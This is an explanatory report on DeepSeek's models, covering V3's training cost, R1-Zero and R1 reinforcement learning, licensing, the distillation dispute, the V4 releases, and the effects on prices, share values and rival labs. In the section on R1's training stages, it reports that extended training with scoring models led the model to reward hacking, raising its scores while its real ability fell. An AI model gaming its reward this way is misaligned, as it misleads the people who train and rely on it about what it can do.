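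The hourly price is less certain than the number of hours. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, so $2 per GPU-hour stands in for the cost of buying, powering and wearing out the hardware during those weeks. At $4 per GPU-hour, the same run would cost $11.2 million.

DeepSeek stated that its total excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. Any failed runs would be among those experiments, since the final run never had to go back to an earlier point. The total also excludes salaries and the cost of the chips when they were used for other work. The $45 million annual payroll assumed earlier for 150 staff is eight times V3's training cost. If SemiAnalysis was right that DeepSeek had about 10,000 H800s, they could supply 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, and V3 used about 3% of that.

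V3 was cheap to train for a company that already had a large cluster and an experienced team. The $6 million figure doesn't show that a newcomer could have built the same model for that amount, and it understates what Liang had to spend to stay near the frontier.

### R1-Zero: learning from checkable answers

V3 answers directly. To make a model that reasons first, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which a model's attempts at a task are scored and its weights are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes an experiment called R1-Zero, which started from the base version of V3, before any training in conversation. DeepSeek gave the model problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers software could check, and asked it to write out its thinking before its answer. The model scored points for correct answers and for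 keeping to the format, and was shown no examples of good reasoning.

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), judges each attempt against the model's other attempts at the same question. For each question the model writes 16 answers, and each answer's advantage is

advantage = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the wording of the correct answers more likely and that of the wrong answers less likely, while limiting how much the model can change in one step. If all 16 answers are correct, nothing changes. An older method, proximal policy optimization, needs a second model of about the same size to estimate how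 well an answer is going. GRPO doesn't need this second model, which saves a lot of memory and computing.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and generated about 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%.

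The answers also grew longer, and R1-Zero increasingly stopped to check or restart its work. Guo and colleagues present this as behaviour that emerged on its own, and the reward was not based on it. But the word "wait", their best-known sign of the change, became common after about step 8,000, and at step 8,200 they doubled the maximum length of an answer. Scores and length both jumped then, so the higher limit probably caused at least part of the change. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that the base model had already been trained on a large amount of worked mathematics and code.

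### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to use. It mixed English and Chinese in one line of thought, and it followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
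3. It had the resulting model answer many questions, kept about 600,000 good answers, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set.
4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning on both checkable and general tasks, with other models scoring the general answers for helpfulness and safety.

In the last stage, DeepSeek used the scoring models for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps. When it trained with them for longer, the model learned to get higher scores while its real ability fell, which is known as reward hacking.

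Guo and colleagues compared the results with V3 and with OpenAI's o1. They took o1's scores from official reports because they had trouble accessing the model from mainland China.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics, %) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, %) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 | 2061 |
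| Aider-Polyglot (editing code, %) | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions, %) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 | not reported |
| SimpleQA (factual recall, %) | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

The extra stages mostly made R1 usable and better at programming. They did little for competition mathematics and lowered its science score by a few points. R1 matched o1 only in kinds of work where software can check the answer, such as mathematics and competitive programming. It was clearly behind on factual recall and code editing.

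Some benchmark questions may also have been in the training text. DeepSeek removed about six million passages that overlapped with mathematics test questions, but admitted that its filter could not catch paraphrases. This possible contamination matters more for the older tests than for AIME 2024, where the V3 base model's score of 15.6% does not suggest that it had memorised the answers.

### What R1 cost

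Guo and colleagues reported R1's cost in a supplement to the Nature version of their paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, and R1's reinforcement learning took about 80 hours on the same chips. Creating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 chip-hours, bringing the total to 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

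This is the cost of turning an existing model into a reasoning model. Adding V3's $5.576 million brings the total to about $5.87 million, and reasoning makes up 5% of that. The total excludes failed attempts and the trial runs, which DeepSeek did on a smaller 30-billion-parameter model using its older A100 chips.

Even so, the $294,000 figure mattered to other labs because anyone with a good base model could afford to try the method, which DeepSeek had explained. One researcher told Scientific American (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, 2025) that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

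### What DeepSeek released and what it kept

DeepSeek published V3's weights in December 2024 under its own licence, which allowed commercial use but prohibited certain purposes. It released R1 under the more permissive MIT License and explicitly allowed people to train other models on R1's answers. In March 2025, it moved V3 to the MIT License with an update. Its 2026 models V4 (Latent, 2026, a personal newsletter) and V4.1-Flash (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*) also use the MIT License. Meta's licence for Llama, by contrast, requires companies with very large numbers of users to ask for permission.

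In the last week of February 2025, DeepSeek also released some of the software behind these methods:

- FlashMLA, which runs multi-head latent attention quickly on Nvidia's Hopper chips
- DeepEP, which moves tokens between experts on different machines
- DeepGEMM, which multiplies 8-bit numbers
- DualPipe, together with a tool that spreads experts evenly across chips
- 3FS, a storage system that feeds training data to the cluster

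A rival would find these parts the hardest to write from the papers alone, so releasing them had practical value. But DeepSeek has not released HAI-LLM, the framework it used to train V3, or the training data. Scientific American noted that the Nature paper did not include the data either.

An outside developer can therefore reuse many of DeepSeek's methods but cannot retrain one of its models from scratch and get the same result. Outsiders also cannot check the training data, so they have to trust DeepSeek's statements about whether it overlaps with test questions or contains text written by rivals' models.

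### Whether DeepSeek trained on rivals' answers

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. The technique is common, and DeepSeek uses it openly on its own models. It used an early model in the R1 series to help train V3 to reason, and it used R1's 800,000 fine-tuning examples to train six smaller models built on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The dispute is over distilling American models whose terms of service forbid customers to use the answers to build competitors.

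According to Scientific American, the press reported in January 2025 that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. This could have made R1 better with less computing. The reports gave outsiders little evidence with which to check the suspicion.

DeepSeek responded during the Nature paper's peer review, telling the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the paper, Guo and colleagues wrote that the V3 base model was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books. They acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have picked up some of those models' knowledge indirectly. They said they had not included such text on purpose.

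The R1-Zero experiment gives this reply some support. The base model's AIME score rose fivefold without any reasoning examples, which shows that DeepSeek had a way to teach reasoning without copying it. OpenAI also showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning, so there was little to copy directly. But the two statements cover only pre-training text and reasoning examples. They don't address whether the ordinary conversational examples that DeepSeek used to fine-tune V3, some of which it reused for R1, included answers from American models.

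The accusations became more specific in February 2026. Anthropic said that three Chinese labs had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models, and attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US congressional committee that month. Anthropic described the pattern of the traffic but did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot check its claim. If the number is right, the exchanges are a tiny amount of data compared with the trillions of tokens used in pre-training, but they could matter in fine-tuning, for which R1 used about 800,000 examples in total.

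V3's training data almost certainly included some text written by OpenAI's models, as DeepSeek admits, but R1's gains in reasoning can be explained without copying. The claim that DeepSeek later collected rivals' answers deliberately comes from its competitors, though only they can see the traffic to their models.

### V4 and V4.1

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 in two sizes, Pro and Flash. Both can take in a million tokens, enough for several long books. Attention requires a great deal of computation and memory at that length, and DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two ways to reduce this. Some layers merge neighbouring cache entries and attend only to the relevant merged entries, while others merge far more entries together and attend to all the merged entries. For a million-token text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the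 cache that V3.2 needed.

V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. If the computing needed grows with the product of these two numbers, its main run took about three times as much computing as V3's and cost roughly $16 million at the same $2 an hour. This estimate is rough because it ignores changes in design and hardware.

V4 used some Chinese hardware. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek unveils new, low-cost V4 AI models* reported that V4 runs on Huawei's latest chips, and *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training of the V4 family on Huawei's Ascend machines. Running or post-training a model takes far less computing than pre-training it, so neither source shows that DeepSeek could do its largest training runs without Nvidia chips. The Indian Express also wrote that DeepSeek had trained its earlier models on H20 chips, but DeepSeek's own reports list the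 H800 for both V3 and R1.

DeepSeek replaced the previews with finished versions over the summer, then introduced a new design, V4.1. The index scores in the table come from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which combines nine tests into one number. The scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, come from DeepSeek.

| Release | Date (2026) | Parameters (active) | Score |
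|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro preview | 24 April | 1.6 trillion (49bn) | Index: 44 |
| V4-Flash preview | 24 April | 284bn (13bn) | Index: 40 |
| V4-Flash-0731 | Late July | 284bn (13bn) | Index: 50 |
| V4-Pro-0813 | 13 August | 1.6 trillion (49bn) | Index: 53 |
| V4.1-Flash | 10 September | 552bn (8bn reading, 16bn writing) | Exam: up to 39.1 |
| V4.1-Flash-1017 | 17 October | 552bn (8bn reading, 16bn writing) | Exam: up to 42.6 |

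V4-Pro was the second-best open-weight model in April, behind Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The firm scored V4-Pro at 52 then and 44 by August, evidently because it had changed its scale, so scores from different months are not comparable. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 was the best open model on the August scale, at 57. The finished V4-Pro was four points behind.

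The Indian Express' *DeepSeek launches V4 Pro at prices up to 14 times higher* compared the finished V4-Pro's score of 53 with 40 for V4-Flash. This made the improvement look larger than it was, because 40 was the April Flash's score. The cheaper model's July version had reached 50, only three points below V4-Pro.

DeepSeek estimated in the V4 report that its model trailed the best closed ones by three to six months. But for the August V4-Pro it reported 87.9 on Terminal-Bench, a test of working through a computer's command line, against 88 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro model with stronger AI agent capabilities*. On version 2.1 of the test, two outside firms got much lower results, 78.7 from Artificial Analysis and 54.7 from Vals AI, according to DeepLearning.AI's *deepseek v4 pro gets refreshed*. They used different harnesses, the software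 that lets a model issue commands and see the results. DeepSeek published its own harness, so others can check the higher score, but the gap suggests that V4-Pro performs best with that harness.

V4.1-Flash raises the same doubt. DeepSeek says the October version scored 77.0 on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, three points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and four above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as reported in Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released newer flagship models in September. Franzen, who saw early outside tests of the September version, found that they suggested good performance for the price but no clear lead in ability. On this evidence, DeepSeek was close behind the best closed models on some coding tasks in late 2026, at a small fraction of their price, but had lost the clear lead among open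 models that R1 gave it.

DeepSeek had not released the larger V4.1-Pro by early November. A Chinese technology story, 凤凰网's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), reported that the company had begun testing it quietly on some users. The evidence was a developer's private test of 50 tasks, on which the current "V4 Pro" scored 64%, up from 48% for the August version. But DeepSeek (2026) had announced in *Introducing DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* that from 14 September all V4-Pro API requests would go to V4.1-Flash until V4.1-Pro was ready. If the developer used the API, the higher score may have come from the October V4.1-Flash rather than V4.1-Pro.

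## What the releases did to prices, share values and rival labs

DeepSeek's engineering savings first affected the rest of the industry through low prices. V2 went on sale in China in May 2024 at about one yuan (14 US cents) per million tokens, and by the end of the month most of the country's large technology companies had cut their own prices.

### The price war of May 2024

Readers can piece together the order of the price cuts from ChinaTalk's translation of the 2024 Waves interview, Yicai's *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War* and KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*.

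| May 2024 | Company | New price |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek | V2 at 1 yuan per million tokens |
| About 11 May | Zhipu AI, a start-up now called Z.AI | Cheaper entry-level model |
| 15 May | ByteDance, the owner of TikTok | Doubao at 0.8 yuan per million tokens |
| 21 May | Alibaba | Qwen-Long cut from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan |
| 21 May, four hours later | Baidu, China's main search company | Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite free |
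| Soon afterwards | Tencent | Hunyuan-Lite free, Hunyuan-Pro cut by 70% |
| Soon afterwards | iFlytek, a speech-technology company | Spark Lite free |

Many of the steepest price cuts applied to small models. iFlytek still charged 21 yuan per million tokens for its top model, 21 times V2's price. Yicai described Baidu's two free models as flagships, but Fortune (2024) reported that the company was charging 59.90 yuan a month for Ernie Bot 4.0, its best model. Liang told Waves that Zhipu's models comparable to V2 had also stayed expensive. He considered ByteDance the first to really follow DeepSeek because it cut the price of its flagship.

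Liang said he had not meant to start a price war. "We just accidentally became a catfish," he told Waves, using a Chinese business term for a newcomer that stirs up a sluggish market. He had not expected companies with higher costs to match his price at a loss. His account is believable, since DeepSeek had no consumer product to promote at the time and its rivals were ready to cut prices anyway. Fortune noted that Chinese companies often slash prices to win market share, and that Alibaba, Tencent and the retailer JD were already fighting a separate price war over cloud computing. Chen and Zheng (2024), in *Baidu Follows Alibaba's Steep LLM Price Cut*, reported that Baidu's offer covered all business users. Baidu announced it only hours after Alibaba's cut, so it looks more like a reply to Alibaba than to DeepSeek.

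The May price cuts made AI cheaper for Chinese developers. They are not evidence that any lab trained its next model sooner because of V2, since a company can change its prices within hours without changing its training plans.

### 20 to 28 January 2025

R1 reached the stock market a week late.

- **Monday 20 January:** DeepSeek released R1. American markets did not trade because of a public holiday.
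- **Tuesday 21 January:** Trading resumed with no panic. OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres.
- **Friday 24 January:** Meta said it would spend $60 billion to $65 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, mostly for AI.
- **Sunday 26 January:** DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.
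- **Monday 27 January:** Traders were selling technology shares before New York opened, as Vishnoi and Hsu (2025) reported in *DeepSeek shakes up stocks as traders fear for U.S. tech leadership*. Nvidia closed 17% down.
- **Tuesday 28 January:** European technology shares kept falling, but Nvidia rose nearly 6% in Frankfurt, according to Gulf Today's *DeepSeek's AI model jolts global tech firms as Nvidia loses nearly $600b* (2025).

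Bloomberg put Nvidia's one-day loss in market value at $589 billion, in a story carried by The Edge Singapore. Reuters put it at $593 billion, in a story carried by The Standard as *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff*. Either figure is more than double the previous record for an American company, the $279 billion Nvidia had lost in one day the September before. Nvidia began the day as the world's most valuable company and ended it third, behind Apple and Microsoft, according to heise online's *DeepSeek hype*. Siemens Energy, a German company that sells power equipment to data centres, lost an even larger share of its value.

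Shares in companies that buy AI chips did much better than shares in companies that make them. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) measured price changes from the close on 24 January to the close on 27 January. The main index of American-listed chip shares fell 9.1%, while Meta rose 1.9% and Amazon rose 0.2%, but Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 4.2%.

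The delay is odd because DeepSeek had published the most startling number, V3's training cost, in December, and R1's weights and prices had been public since 20 January. Over the following week, many more people heard about them. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, found that American Google searches for DeepSeek jumped on the release date, climbed all week and peaked on 28 January. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) dates the peak of public attention to 27 January. The size of the fall was therefore partly due to how nervous investors already were about AI spending, as well as to what R1 could do.

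### Why investors sold, and the argument against selling

Nvidia's share price rested on the expectation that technology companies would keep buying far more chips each year. If a small Chinese lab could train and run a model close to OpenAI's best with a fraction of the usual computing, those purchases might be unnecessary. Li (2025), in *Nvidia Wipes out Nearly $600 Billion in Market Value*, quoted the investment bank Jefferies, which thought DeepSeek had punctured some of the "capex euphoria" that followed the Stargate and Meta announcements. (Capex, or capital expenditure, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres.)

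The opposing argument is that cheaper AI raises the demand for chips. Total demand is the number of tokens people use multiplied by the computing each token needs. Suppose a new method cuts the computing per token to a tenth and prices fall in step. Chip demand then falls only if usage grows less than tenfold. Economists describe how strongly usage responds to price with a number called elasticity, written ε. If ε is constant, then after a tenfold price cut:

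usage is multiplied by 10^ε, and chip demand by 10^(ε − 1)

With an elasticity of 0.5, usage roughly triples and chip demand drops by two-thirds. With an elasticity of 1.5, usage grows 32-fold and chip demand triples. The second outcome is called the Jevons paradox, after the English economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, cited it on social media as the selling began.

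In January 2025 nobody could measure how strongly demand for AI would respond to prices, so forecasts relied on judgment. Brian Colello of the research firm Morningstar kept his estimate of Nvidia's fair value at $130 a share. He doubted that the large cloud companies would pause their plans, according to Morningstar's *AI Stock Rout*. *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (Confino, 2025) reported the view on Wall Street that the reaction was "overdone".

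### What the event studies measured

An event study estimates how far shares moved beyond what the rest of the market would predict. Zhao, a doctoral researcher at Singapore Management University, predicted each company's daily return from the return of the whole market and the gaps in returns between small and large companies and between companies with low and high share prices relative to their book value. Zhao then added up the abnormal returns, which are the differences between actual and predicted returns, over the six trading days from 21 to 28 January.

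The main sample of 3,474 American companies excluded makers of AI models, computers and chips. Zhao counted a company as exposed to generative AI if anyone had mentioned the technology on one of its earnings calls in 2023 or 2024, and 733 were. After adjusting for size, profitability, industry and other traits, the exposed companies' abnormal returns were 1.2 percentage points higher than those of the rest. AI developers and their hardware suppliers, which Zhao examined separately, had an average abnormal return of −4.6%.

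Companies that use AI gained value while companies that sell it lost value, as one would expect if investors thought AI had become cheaper. The gains were larger for companies short of cash and for companies with trade secrets, which they could protect by running R1 on their own machines instead of sending data to a supplier. The gains lasted at least a month, which is evidence against a brief burst of excitement.

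Zhao's paper is a preliminary draft. It measures every company over the same six days, so its result also includes the effect of any other news that helped AI-using companies, such as Stargate. Zhao partly addresses this by running the same test on the six trading days before R1, where the effect disappears. The headline estimate that exposed companies gained $200 billion is less reliable. It multiplies 1.2% by their combined value of $16.7 trillion, but the 1.2% weights every company equally, while a few giants account for much of that value and may have moved differently. Even if the estimate is right, the gain is about a third of what Nvidia alone lost.

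Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied bond yields around 47 model releases. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. Among open releases, the lab being Chinese made no meaningful difference. Björkegren offers several possible reasons for the difference between open and closed releases, including different beliefs about who will profit, and warns that the rise around open releases is sometimes hard to tell from the general trend. If the pattern is real, investors responded more to whether a model was open than to which country it came from.

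### Prices and spending after the shock

Prices fell most at the cheap end of the market. The table gives API prices in dollars per million tokens. R1 cost about one twenty-seventh as much as o1-preview, OpenAI's nearest equivalent.

| Model | Period | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | January 2025 | 15.00 | 60.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | January 2025 | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 0.55 | 2.19 |
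| OpenAI o3-mini | Late January 2025 | 1.10 | 4.40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 10.00 | 50.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 5.00 | 30.00 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, off-peak | September 2026 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

Zhao lists OpenAI, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent among the companies that cut prices in the weeks after R1. OpenAI priced o3-mini at twice R1's rate, still far below what it had charged for earlier reasoning models. Anthropic, however, released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 at the same price as the previous version. In 2026 the best American models cost less than o1-preview had, but GPT-5.6 Sol's output price was 50 times that of V4.1-Flash.

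Customers kept paying more for closed models for some time. According to research cited by Taboga, closed models handled about 80% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models, from May to September 2025. Their average price was $1.86 per million tokens, against $0.23 for open models. Taboga attributes this to reliability, the trouble of switching, and the wish for a supplier that a customer can hold legally responsible. Large savings can outweigh these concerns, and Lindy, an American start-up, reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

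Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had 64% of weekly tokens on OpenRouter when R1 came out and 62% a year later. R1 therefore did not quickly take their customers. By July 2026 their share had dropped to 23%, but their traffic had grown almost 40-fold in the 18 months after R1's release because total use had risen from about half a trillion tokens a week to 58 trillion. OpenRouter's users are unusually willing to change models, so the drop in share is probably smaller elsewhere.

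Capital spending did not fall either, contrary to the fears of investors who sold on 27 January. Meta raised its 2025 plan from $60–65 billion in January to $70–72 billion by October, and Alphabet raised its plan from $75 billion in February to more than $90 billion. Nvidia's revenue grew from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice, though the figures don't establish that cheaper models caused the growth. Reasoning models and agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) use many more tokens per task and would have needed more chips even at the old prices.

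### OpenAI and Meta

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X on 27 January that R1 was impressive for its price and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This is the most direct statement from any rival that it had changed its timetable because of DeepSeek, but Altman did not say which releases he meant.

OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, and the dates suggest that it had planned the release before R1 appeared. It had previewed the model on 20 December, and on 17 January, three days before R1, Altman wrote that it would be ready in about two weeks. It came out exactly two weeks later. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) nevertheless calls the release a response to DeepSeek. OpenAI may have brought forward the release of its research tool, deep research, which came out on 2 February. It must have built most of that product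 before R1 appeared, so any change to the release date was probably a matter of days or weeks.

R1 had a clearer effect on how much of its models' reasoning OpenAI showed users. The company had shown only summaries of o1's reasoning. In a Reddit question session on 31 January, Altman promised a more detailed version and gave "credit to R1 for updating us", and OpenAI introduced it on 6 February.

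In the same session Altman said of OpenAI's closed models that "we have been on the wrong side of history". He added that not all of his colleagues agreed and that a new open-source strategy was not the company's highest priority. On 31 March he announced plans for an open-weight reasoning model, saying that OpenAI had long been thinking about one but had put other things first. He later postponed it twice, the second time for more safety tests. The gpt-oss models came out on 5 August, the first language models whose weights OpenAI had released since GPT-2 in 2019. R1 probably led OpenAI to give an old idea higher priority. The gpt-oss models did not advance the frontier, because they were weaker than GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later.

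OpenAI also changed its plan for its reasoning model o3 that spring. In February Altman said the company would fold o3 into GPT-5, but in April he decided to release it separately, saying that combining everything had proved harder than expected. By then OpenAI had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to compete with as well, so there is little reason to credit DeepSeek with the change.

Meta had the most to lose in prestige, since its Llama family had been the leading open-weight series. In late January, the technology news site The Information, citing unnamed employees, reported that Meta had formed four internal "war rooms" to study how DeepSeek had cut its costs and what data it had used. Mark Zuckerberg told investors on 29 January that the news had "only strengthened our conviction" about open models. Llama 4, released on 5 April, was the first in the family to use a mixture-of-experts design. The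 Information reported that Meta had borrowed from DeepSeek but had also delayed the model because of disappointing results. If so, DeepSeek influenced how Meta built Llama 4 but did not speed up its release.

Some rivals also sold DeepSeek's work. Microsoft and Amazon added R1 to their cloud platforms soon after its release, as its licence allowed.

### Chinese labs

Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max on 29 January, nine days after R1, and claimed that it beat DeepSeek's V3. The date suggests that Alibaba hurried the announcement, since it was the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most of China is on holiday. But Alibaba could not have built the model in reply to R1. It said it had trained Qwen2.5-Max on more than 20 trillion tokens, and a run of that size followed by fine-tuning would take much longer than nine days. Alibaba also kept the weights private. In February it promised to spend at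 least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent in the previous ten. DeepSeek may have influenced that decision, but Alibaba's large cloud business would have needed more capacity anyway.

Baidu changed course more sharply. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had argued in 2024 that closed models were better, but on 13 and 14 February 2025 the company said it would make its Ernie chatbot free and open the weights of its next model. Days later Li told investors that "open-sourcing the best models can greatly help adoption", which he described as a lesson from DeepSeek. Baidu released the Ernie 4.5 weights on 30 June.

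Other Chinese labs released strong open-weight models during 2025, but most had already published weights before R1.

| Lab | Open-weight release in 2025 | Main models open before R1? |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3, 29 April | Yes, many since 2023 |
| Baidu | Ernie 4.5, 30 June | No |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, July | No |
| Z.AI | GLM-4.5, 28 July | Yes, since 2023 |
| MiniMax | M2, 27 October | Yes, from days before R1 |

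Only Baidu and Moonshot switched from closed to open releases. The other three were already releasing models openly, and R1 may have made that practice more valuable.

DeepSeek's releases most plausibly sped up rival labs by giving them techniques to borrow. Moonshot built Kimi K2 on a design very close to V3's, including multi-head latent attention, which spared it much of the trial and error that DeepSeek had gone through. R1's paper gave other labs a working method for training reasoning models, but many were already close to having one. Moonshot published a paper on its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1, and Alibaba and Google had previewed reasoning models late in 2024. DeepSeek saved some labs months of work, but those nearest the frontier had already started on reasoning because of OpenAI's o1.

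Chinese businesses adopted the model quickly. Zhao asked listed Chinese companies on investor question-and-answer sites whether they used DeepSeek. Of the 925 that replied, 23.2% said they had already deployed it and 31.6% said they planned to. These figures are probably too high, because companies with something to announce had more reason to answer.

### The 2026 releases and Chinese share prices

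By 2026 the companies most exposed to a cheap Chinese model were other Chinese labs. MiniMax and Z.AI went public in January 2026, so investors could buy shares in firms whose main product is a language model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Taboga compared the market's response with its response in January 2025.

| Change over the period | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
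|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| American-listed chip shares | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Z.AI | not listed | −35.1% |

K3 was close to the best American models but not especially cheap. Taboga thinks R1 changed beliefs about how much computing AI needs, while K3 added one more supplier to a crowded market. Until K3's release, Z.AI had the top-rated open-weight model. Alibaba also develops models, but it earns money from shops, cloud services and many other businesses, and its shares barely moved. The comparison does not establish cause, because a general fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran overlapped with the July dates.

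K3 entered Artificial Analysis's index in third place, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A few days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place. Some commentators suspect that American labs hold back finished models to answer rivals' releases. Taboga found no public evidence for this. Training would have taken Anthropic months, so K3 could have affected little more than the release date of Opus 5.

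DeepSeek then made its prices harder to match. In early August it halved the price of V4-Flash and postponed a planned surcharge for busy hours, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek releases cheaper new AI model as China's price war intensifies* (2026). The surcharge arrived with V4.1-Flash on 10 September and made peak rates double the off-peak ones. The new model's most unusual price was for text it had recently processed and could reuse from a cache, which Franzen gives as $0.003 per million tokens off-peak. A coding agent that rereads a 200,000-token project 100 times reads 20 million tokens, which would cost 6 cents at that rate and $3 at the ordinary input price.

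Shares in MiniMax and Z.AI fell more than 8% in Hong Kong that day and Alibaba's fell more than 2%, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek's low-cost model deals fresh blow to rivals OpenAI, Z.AI*. These falls seem to have been measured at the day's lows rather than at the close, since Lianhe Zaobao's *中美AI价格战加剧 DeepSeek推超低价模型*, citing the same Bloomberg reporting, describes them as temporary. Samsung and SK Hynix, which make memory chips, lost more than 3% each the next day, after DeepSeek announced that V4.1-Flash needed a smaller cache and therefore less of the fast memory they sell. Ha Seok-keun of Eugene Asset Management expected the worry to be brief, and thought that new models from Meta and OpenAI would do more to raise demand for chips. There had been a similar argument about chip demand, on a larger scale, in January 2025.

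Artificial Analysis called the region around DeepSeek on its price and performance chart a "death zone", where a competitor must be cheaper or clearly better to survive. That describes the position of MiniMax and Z.AI fairly well, but V4.1-Flash explains only a small part of their losses. Mint's *China AI Model Stocks' $150 Billion Drop Shows No Sign of Easing* reported in October that Z.AI's shares had fallen 81% from their June high. The K3 fall and an 8% drop in September would together have taken them from 100 to about 60, but they were at 19. Investors also worried that neither MiniMax nor Z.AI was profitable, that early shareholders would be free to sell in January, and that listings by DeepSeek and Moonshot would draw money away. Anthropic and OpenAI had also cut prices to reduce the Chinese labs' advantage. MiniMax released a cheaper and better model, M3.1 Flash, that same week, but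 its shares still fell below their IPO price.

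## The commercial explanation: profit postponed

Drug companies spend years on trials before they sell anything, but they still aim to make money. According to the commercial explanation, the same is true of DeepSeek, and the fundraising and listing plans of 2026 are the next step.

### Who makes the argument

Much of the evidence for this explanation comes from Liang himself. In the unconfirmed May 2026 transcript, an investor asked whether DeepSeek had a model to learn from, such as Bell Labs, the AT&T research laboratory that invented the transistor. Liang answered that "Bell Labs explicitly didn't need to commercialise, whereas we explicitly do", in The Low Down's translation. He said DeepSeek was a company and had to survive, and that it might later support itself with income from business customers. He also thought many great companies had pursued something beyond profit and done better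 business because of it.

Two National Business Daily reporters, 李 and 温 (2026), published long extracts from the transcript in Chinese in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*. In them Liang calls restraint a commercial consideration and says that history would abandon any company that tried to keep all the benefits of AI for itself. He compares the consumer market of 2025 to sesame seeds and the opportunities ahead to a watermelon. He states the idea most plainly in *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, a list of 118 remarks from the same meeting published by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The sums in AI are so large, he says, that even a small part would be huge, so DeepSeek need not think yet about which part to take. He has no doubt that AGI will be worth a great deal commercially, and he puts raising the chance of building it ahead of his share of the proceeds.

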